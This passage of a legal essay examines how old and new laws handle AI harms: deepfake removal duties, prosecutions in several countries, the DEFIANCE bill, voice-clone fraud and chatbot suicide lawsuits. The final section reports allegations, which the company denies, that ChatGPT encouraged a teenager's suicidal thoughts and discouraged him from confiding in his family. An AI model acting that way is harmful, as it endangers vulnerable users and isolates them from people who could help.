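Section 3 of the Take It Down Act created a faster procedure. Since 19 May 2026 a victim has been able to send a site a signed removal request. According to the National Law Review, the request must identify the picture, state in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and give her contact details. The site must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This applies whether the picture is real or fake, and regardless of who made it or why, so she does not have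 to prove the points on which older claims failed.

If the site ignores her, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day the duty took effect. A week earlier, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation.

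The agency then turned to nudify tools. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC urged the operators to comply immediately or face legal action. In the letters, FTC staff say they have "reason to believe" that a site has broken the rules, which is an accusation and not a finding. The removal duty also suits these sites poorly, because the woman in a picture seldom knows which site made it and so has nothing to identify in a request. The FTC can punish a site for having no request procedure, but an operator could quickly set one up and continue to sell nude images.

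The duty works better against pictures on public sites, but it only requires a platform to look for identical copies. Cropping an image or changing its colours makes a different file, so the victim may have to report each altered version, and the law does not require the platform to block new ones.

Critics worry more that sites will remove too much. American copyright law, the source of the notice-and-removal idea, lets the person who posted the material object and have it restored. The Take It Down Act provides no such procedure and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A company has two days to decide and faces a possible $53,088 penalty for keeping the picture but none for deleting it, so it will usually delete it. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CyberScoop that the fines give platforms a strong incentive to take down anything people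 report. People could file false requests to remove news photographs, political satire or the work of consenting adult performers.

This is a real drawback, and legislators could reduce it by letting people contest a removal while the picture stays offline. It does not justify returning to the old law, under which a site could ignore a victim indefinitely. Australia instead has a government regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, who can order individuals and websites to remove sexual deepfakes, so an official looks at the complaint before anyone faces a penalty. That reduces mistakes but depends on having enough officials.

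The Act has also helped prosecutors close sites that specialize in fakes. Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, reports that US authorities announced in June 2026 that they had seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, after Italian police drew attention to them. The sites offered sexual fakes of politicians, journalists, athletes and several countries' first ladies. French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them.

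### What prosecutors have charged

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, but offences that predate it must account for at least 12 years of his 15-year sentence. According to Beck, the indictment contained one count of publishing digital forgeries, two of cyberstalking and one of producing child abuse material. A forgery count carries at most two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

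This is partly because the Act became law only weeks before federal agents arrested him in June 2025, so the new offence could cover only the end of his campaign. Ohio had no statute on deepfakes, as Cole points out, so until then the local police had only general offences to work with.

Police had enough evidence against Strahler. One victim and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Beck reports that Strahler sent them while posing as a sympathetic friend, and that he admitted it two days after she went to the police. Officers charged him with a minor offence, and a court ordered him not to contact her, but by April he was sending the pictures to her coworkers. Better enforcement of Ohio's existing laws would have protected her sooner than a new law would have. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated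 obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and access to over 100 web-based models, so blocking any one tool would hardly have slowed him.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography*, Joshua Stilman's conduct ended in March 2025. The Act did not exist yet, so federal prosecutors could charge him only with older offences.

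Two prosecutions in New York will test the new offence more directly. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a 51-year-old New Jersey man who had allegedly posted AI videos of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. They also charged a 20-year-old from Texas with publishing about 113 albums of at least 50 women, including one made from high school graduation pictures. Neither man is alleged to have pursued his victims as Strahler did, so prosecutors would have had trouble proving cyberstalking. Beck thinks the Act is proving useful against prolific offenders but doubts it will do much about the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures. *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (Michigan Public, 2026) also cites experts who say such prosecutions are becoming harder.

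In England, Brandon Tyler received a five-year sentence for both the dedicated sharing offence and harassment. The maximum for a single count of sharing is two years, so a judge can reach five only by adding counts together or relying on a more serious charge.

South Korea has used its statute for longer and punished offenders more harshly. *Asia Business Daily's 'Seoul National University Nth Room' Main Perpetrator's Sentence Reduced to 9 Years* describes a group that made about 100 sexual fakes between July 2021 and April 2024 and distributed about 1,700. Police confirmed 61 victims, 12 of them from Seoul National University, where the main offender, Park, had studied. He ran more than 20 Telegram rooms and sent some victims their own pictures to mock them. In April 2025 the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence from ten years to nine because he had settled with some victims. One accomplice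 received three and a half years and another four and a half.

The main charge came from the 2020 statute, and its purpose requirement was easy to meet because Park had distributed so much. Prosecutors added charges under the older law on sexual exploitation of children because some victims were minors. Getting the case to trial was harder. Police had earlier suspended inquiries into several women's complaints without identifying anyone, and an activist who spent about two years undercover in Park's chat room helped to catch him.

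Australia's first sentence under its 2024 federal deepfake law was much lighter. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that William Hamish Yeates created and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl. In October 2026 the judge found no malicious motive and released him on conditions. The Australian offence does not require malice, so this finding could not prevent his conviction. It evidently still affected his sentence, and motive may often matter at sentencing under dedicated statutes that leave it out of the definition of the crime.

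| Offender | Counts under older law | Counts under a dedicated statute | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strahler, Ohio | Cyberstalking; obscene images of children | Publishing digital forgeries | 15 years |
| Stilman, Michigan | Cyberstalking | None | Up to 5 years possible |
| Tyler, Essex | Harassment | Sharing intimate images | 5 years |
| Park, Seoul | Child sexual exploitation material | Making and distributing fakes | 9 years |
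| Yoo, Inha University case | Stalking | Distributing fakes | 1 year |
| Yeates, Australia | None reported | Creating and distributing fakes | No time in jail |

The longest sentences went to men who had also committed crimes against children under older laws or run a large operation. Convicting someone who did neither often depends on a dedicated statute, and the sentence may be modest.

### The DEFIANCE bill

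American victims still lack a clear federal right to sue over a fake. The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), which senators passed on 13 January 2026, would add one to section 6851. Defendants could no longer argue that the picture shows someone else's body, because the bill covers a forgery that falsely represents either the person or "the conduct or content that makes the visual depiction intimate". Nor could they avoid liability by labelling the image as fake.

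A woman could sue anyone who knowingly shared the fake, made or held it intending to share it, or solicited and received it, if the defendant knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented. She could claim either fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. Courts could let her sue under a pseudonym and could keep the pictures in their custody, which would reduce the risk that a lawsuit exposes her further.

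The bill also covers a man who makes a fake and keeps it, but only if he knew or recklessly ignored that making it harmed the woman depicted or was reasonably likely to. The defendant in a case like Minnesota's would argue that a picture nobody was meant to see could not be expected to harm anyone. The women would reply that such pictures come to light often enough for any maker to foresee it. The bill does not specify which view judges should adopt, and a defendant would certainly also raise the First Amendment.

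The DEFIANCE Act has stalled in the House of Representatives. In July Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsors the House version, said people should ask Jim Jordan, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, why it had not moved, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026). Senator Lindsey Graham, one of the bill's main Republican supporters, died that month. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) describes a further appeal on 17 November, and Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists the Senate's text as held at the House desk without a vote. If the House does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse, as it did after the Senate first passed it in 2024.

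## Whether other AI harms will need new law

Virginia's legislators covered synthetic intimate images less than two years after the videos appeared on Reddit, while Canada's took more than eight. People now use AI to harm others in many other ways, and legislators must decide for each whether to write a new statute or leave courts to apply the old ones. Lawyers debated much the same question about the internet in the 1990s.

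### The law of the horse

The federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no such subject. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) compared it to a course on horses. Courts decide many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about contract or injury law. Easterbrook wanted lawyers to work out sound general rules and then apply them to computers.

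He thought lawyers' predictions about technology were usually wrong, so a law written to fit one would soon fit badly. He expected his own knowledge of networks to be out of date in five years, if not five months. He also thought a change in cost was no reason to change the law. The internet made copying cheaper, as the printing press had, and this might justify more prosecutors but not redefining what people may copy.

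The argument about cost applies to synthetic intimate images, because people could paste one person's head onto another's body long before AI made it easy. Easterbrook's advice is sound if the old rule covered that conduct. If it did not, easier tools let anyone with a phone exploit a gap that few people used before. Law professor Rebecca Tushnet told the Harvard Gazette that a difference in degree can sometimes be a difference in kind, and that the scale and realism of deepfakes might be an example.

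Easterbrook also hoped that people would solve many problems by bargaining, as when an author and a reader agree on a price for a copy. But a woman has no dealings with the stranger who nudifies her photograph. His essay is a weak argument against reforms like Canada's, because he wanted legislators to clarify any rule that the internet had made unclear, as Canada's new definition of an intimate image does.

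In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook that the internet does have a general lesson for lawyers. Software limits what people can do, much as law does, so a government can regulate people by requiring changes to the software. The Dutch court took this approach when it ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in images, without waiting to identify its users.

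### How technology unsettles a rule

Most inventions cause no legal difficulty. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, the Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses observes that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she retells the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's story about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

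She finds that difficulties arise when technology lets people do something new, and she sorts them into four types. Synthetic intimate images have produced all four.

| Problem | One of her examples | Synthetic intimate images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New conduct may need its own rules | Traffic rules | Bans on nudify tools |
| It is unclear how an old rule applies | After IVF, a child's "mother" could be the woman who supplied the egg or the one who gave birth | Whether the federal right to sue covers altered pictures |
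| An old rule covers too much or too little | US disability law might not protect a healthy person whose genes made an illness likely | Canada's old definition, on two trial rulings |
| An old rule has lost its use | A 1992 US law on digital copying, designed for tapes | South Korea's ban on making obscene "objects", once pictures became files |

Friedman (2001) writes in *Does Technology Require New Law?* that technology can change facts the law implicitly assumed, and so make its categories obsolete or even meaningless. The older intimate-image offences mostly made one such assumption, that a camera had recorded the victim.

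A common remedy is to write laws that do not mention any particular technology, but Bennett Moses doubts that this can work for long. Instead of requiring cars to have anti-lock brakes, for example, a law could set a maximum stopping distance and let manufacturers choose the brakes. That would still unfairly rule out a future car that stops slowly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Legislators could avoid every such problem by requiring everyone to preserve human life, but manufacturers could not learn from that how to build a car. She concludes that courts, agencies and law reform bodies have to keep the law up to date after legislators write it.

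Canada's old intimate-image offence supports her doubts. It covered a recording "made by any means", which is very neutral wording, but it still failed to cover synthetic images because of the word "recording". But she is too generous to legislators when she argues that, if technology upsets a rule, people may blame them for responding slowly but not for the original wording. That excuse does not work for Canada, where officials had discussed altered images in 2013, or for England, where Parliament expressly excluded them in 2015.

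### American regulators and old law

In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Officials from the Justice Department and two other federal agencies joined her in promising to use their existing powers. Her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, has reversed some of her decisions but also favours relying on existing law. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* quotes his view that officials should enforce it against conduct involving AI "no differently than when it does not". In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the agency would use its existing powers against AI-aided fraud but should not become a general regulator of the technology (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

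Khan and Ferguson disagree about how far existing law extends. Rytr sells an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. Under Khan, the FTC alleged that the tool gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the service. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the FTC set that order aside in December 2025, reasoning that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known that users would break the law.

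The statute was the same both times, so an official's promise to enforce existing law against AI settles very little about toolmakers. The reasoning in the Rytr case could help the developer of a general-purpose image model, but it should not help a nudify site operator who advertises nudes of women who have not consented, because he is inviting the misuse.

The FTC has also begun to use existing law to argue against new law. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act wherever the two conflict. This is a stronger position than Khan's, because a regulator can believe that existing law covers most AI harms without opposing new state laws.

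Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, defended his reform to members of Parliament by saying that people were using "new technologies to commit old crimes", according to openparliament.ca. He meant that the old law's wording needed updating, but the phrase could equally support Easterbrook, since an old law should cover an old crime.

Fedorczyk makes a broader argument for dedicated offences. Criminal law can shape what people consider acceptable, and sexual deepfakes also harm women who have not yet been targeted. Many of them know that anyone could make such a picture of them, and they may post less about themselves to avoid it. A conviction for misusing personal data or offending public decency poorly expresses what the offender did wrong. It is harder to establish how much such convictions change attitudes, and the tolerance of sexual deepfakes found in the Crest Advisory survey suggests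 that a statute alone may not change them quickly.

### A hypothesis about wording

The cases on synthetic intimate images suggest a hypothesis about when older law will cover other AI harms.

- If a law describes what someone does to another person, such as threatening, pursuing or deceiving them, it still applies when the offender uses AI.
- If a law describes a kind of thing, such as a recording or a printed object, it does not apply when software produces something else.
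- Legislators therefore need to act only where the older law depends on the thing.

In the Halifax case, a man pleaded guilty to criminal harassment but was acquitted, on the same facts, of the charge that required a "visual recording". In South Korea, a student who ordered 17 composite nudes escaped conviction because the files were not "objects".

No court whose ruling survives in these cases excused a blackmailer or a stalker because the picture was fake. But laws against such conduct have gaps. English blackmail law does not cover a demand for sex, harassment law does not cover a single post to eight friends, and neither kind of law covers someone like the Hong Kong student, who kept his files private. These gaps would exist even if the pictures were real photographs, but AI greatly increased the number of people who could exploit them.

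Counting convictions also overstates the evidence for this premise, because most of the offenders pleaded guilty. The Canadian acquittals followed full legal argument, and if more defendants had fought the harassment charges, some might have won.

The Dutch ruling shows most clearly that a law about a thing can reach synthetic images. The offence concerned sexual images, and the Dutch word for "image" was broad enough to cover a deepfake. The word "representation" in Canada's definition of child abuse material was also broad enough. Taiwanese prosecutors won a conviction against Chu Yu-chen under another law about a thing, in this case "personal data".

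A 1991 US statute restricts automated phone calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the restriction applies to AI-cloned voices because they are artificial. Congress had used a word broad enough to cover a technology that did not yet exist.

The distinction between conduct and things is therefore only a rough guide. It matters more whether a law's wording implies a source or an event that AI has made unnecessary. "Recording" implies that something happened in front of a device, while "image" and "artificial voice" do not. Even this test cannot predict every result, because some judges interpret wording more broadly than others. Ontario's appeal judges, for example, counted an unsaved video call as a recording.

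### What waiting costs

Legislators who wait to see how courts apply the old law get better evidence of where the gaps are. Fraser could cite court decisions that showed the problem, which are more persuasive than hypothetical cases. But waiting also means that people are harmed before the law changes. Canada's new definition cannot apply to the pictures that the Halifax man had already sent, so he cannot be convicted of that offence for what he did to the five women.

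A new law cannot punish someone for making or sharing a fake before the law took effect, but it can still help earlier victims by regulating what people do now with old pictures. A site that receives a removal request under the Take It Down Act must act on it even if someone posted the fake years earlier. A ban on possession normally applies to anyone who keeps the files after the ban takes effect.

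Waiting can also fail to produce evidence that new law is needed, since many gaps in existing law never come before a judge and legislators may hear of them only because victims campaign.

### What legislating early costs

Some early statutes describe the technology of the moment, which can make it unclear what they cover. Mohlin points out that Delaware's definition of a deepfake mentions generative adversarial networks "or other digital technology". Developers have largely moved on to diffusion models. American courts often interpret general words in light of the specific ones beside them, so she expects a court to read the definition as covering diffusion models but perhaps not a fake made by hand in Photoshop.

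Virginia's 2019 law protects a person only if the maker used that person's own image. This covers nudify tools and ordinary face swaps, but Mohlin expects future models to produce a recognisable likeness from a written description alone. Indiana's definition, by contrast, is too broad. It covers explicit images created or modified with almost any software, and Mohlin thinks it would include a digital version of a 1984 cartoon in *The Nation* that showed Henry Kissinger having sex with a figure whose head was the globe.

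Copying a definition from one kind of harm to another is also a danger. California and Alabama use nearly the same definition for sexual deepfakes as for election deepfakes, and it requires that a reasonable person would take the picture as authentic. That requirement suits elections, where the harm comes from misleading voters, but a woman can suffer badly from a sexual fake even if it fools nobody.

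Mohlin would define the offence by what the picture shows, as Florida and Minnesota do. Such a law would cover another person's nude body, or an invented one, presented as the victim's, whatever software produced it. This drafting is better and would have avoided the trouble over "recording". Bennett Moses would probably expect it to become outdated eventually too. Mohlin's proposed wording covers "media", for example, and a court might not apply that to a lifelike doll with a real woman's face.

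Early laws can also restrict lawful speech. Tushnet cites the pornography about Marie Antoinette that circulated before the French Revolution, which was political as well as obscene. She thinks letting the government decide which manipulated images are bad would be extremely dangerous. The risk is greatest with broad laws, such as Minnesota's ban on tools, and much smaller with an offence limited to realistic sexual images of people who did not consent. Even a narrow offence could cover some satire of politicians, so Congress excluded matters of public concern from the Take It Down Act.

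New statutes also accumulate, as England's image offences have since 2015. Working out which offence was in force at the time of the conduct is a nuisance for police, but overlapping offences are much better than having no offence to charge.

The argument for waiting is much stronger against regulating a whole class of software than against amending one definition in an existing offence, as Canada did. Such an amendment poses little risk to speech and is easy to correct, while regulating software poses a far greater one.

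### Fraud by cloned voice

In November 2026 a Florida judge sentenced David Sanchez to 47 months in prison for impersonating the online streamer N3ON. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez persuaded the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that N3ON would promote it. He set up accounts in the streamer's name, signed agreements as N3ON and sent an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice to confirm the deal. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

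Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, neither of which is specific to AI. Aggravated identity theft applies when someone uses another person's identity while committing certain other felonies, such as wire fraud. It adds a fixed two years to the sentence, so it accounts for 24 of his 47 months. Because he had also used N3ON's name, nobody needed to decide whether a cloned voice counts as part of a person's identity.

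The case supports the premise about conduct. Fraud means getting money by deceit, so the fake voice helped to prove the crime, whereas the Halifax case ended in an acquittal because the pictures were fake. Larger cases rely on the same kind of law. Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) puts the alleged thefts in one of them at about $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that police arrested the three suspects in Europe and that they are awaiting extradition on charges including conspiracy and money laundering. Extradition is easier for fraud or extortion than for a synthetic intimate image.

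AI voice scams also target individuals. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) describes how Deborah Del Mastro heard what sounded like her terrified daughter on the telephone. The federal ransom offence covers demands for the release of "any kidnapped person", so a defendant could argue that nobody had been kidnapped. This is the same kind of wording problem as "recording", but it matters much less because a prosecutor can charge wire fraud or ordinary extortion instead. The main difficulty is finding the caller, and Easterbrook's answer of more enforcement seems right for that.

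The analogy with intimate images fails because fraud law protects the people who lose money, and a case about a fake nude has no equivalent victims. The counterpart to the woman in the picture is N3ON, whose voice Sanchez used without permission. Federal identity theft law covered the misuse of his identity only because the impersonation was part of another serious crime. If Sanchez had cloned the voice only to amuse his friends by making N3ON say humiliating things, fraud law would not have applied. N3ON would then have had to rely on publicity rights, defamation and emotional distress claims, with the weaknesses described earlier.

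### Chatbots and self-harm

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

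If a person had sent such messages, existing criminal law might well have applied. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. In England, intentionally encouraging suicide is a crime. These laws describe what one person does to another and do not depend on any kind of object, so under the hypothesis they should extend to AI.

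Existing criminal laws do not reach a case like Adam Raine's, or at least not easily. The hypothesis assumes that a person is using AI to harm somebody, but no OpenAI employee wrote to Raine or knew what ChatGPT was generating for him. A chatbot cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company's managers were criminally reckless about the risk. That is possible in principle but far harder than proving what Carter wrote in her messages.

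Civil law has done more. In May 2025 a judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Product liability fits these deaths better than it fits Grok's pictures, because the harm is physical. But the families must prove causation, which is rarely a problem with a fake nude. A suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's decision to die. As with Grok's pictures, it is also unsettled who created the output for the purposes of Section 230.

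Regulators can again use older laws on misleading claims if a company exaggerates how safe its chatbot is. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a note on Ferguson's April testimony, lists harm to children among the areas where the agency enforces existing statutes. Laws on misleading claims would not help the family of someone who used a chatbot whose maker made no claims about its safety.

California legislated on "companion chatbots" without waiting for the courts. Since 1 January 2026, their operators have had to maintain a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and people injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Like the intimate-image laws, the statute is defined by a kind of product, and developers of general-purpose assistants may dispute whether theirs is a companion. The definition may become outdated as companions and assistants merge.

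Mohlin's solution for images would not work for chatbots. Legislators can describe a forbidden picture because anyone who looks at a fake nude can see what is wrong with it. But a chatbot's reply that comforts one user may encourage another to hurt himself, depending on what he has been writing for the past month. A useful law on chatbots therefore has to regulate how companies test them, watch for signs of danger and respond. Most of the older laws that victims of synthetic intimate images relied on contain no such duties.
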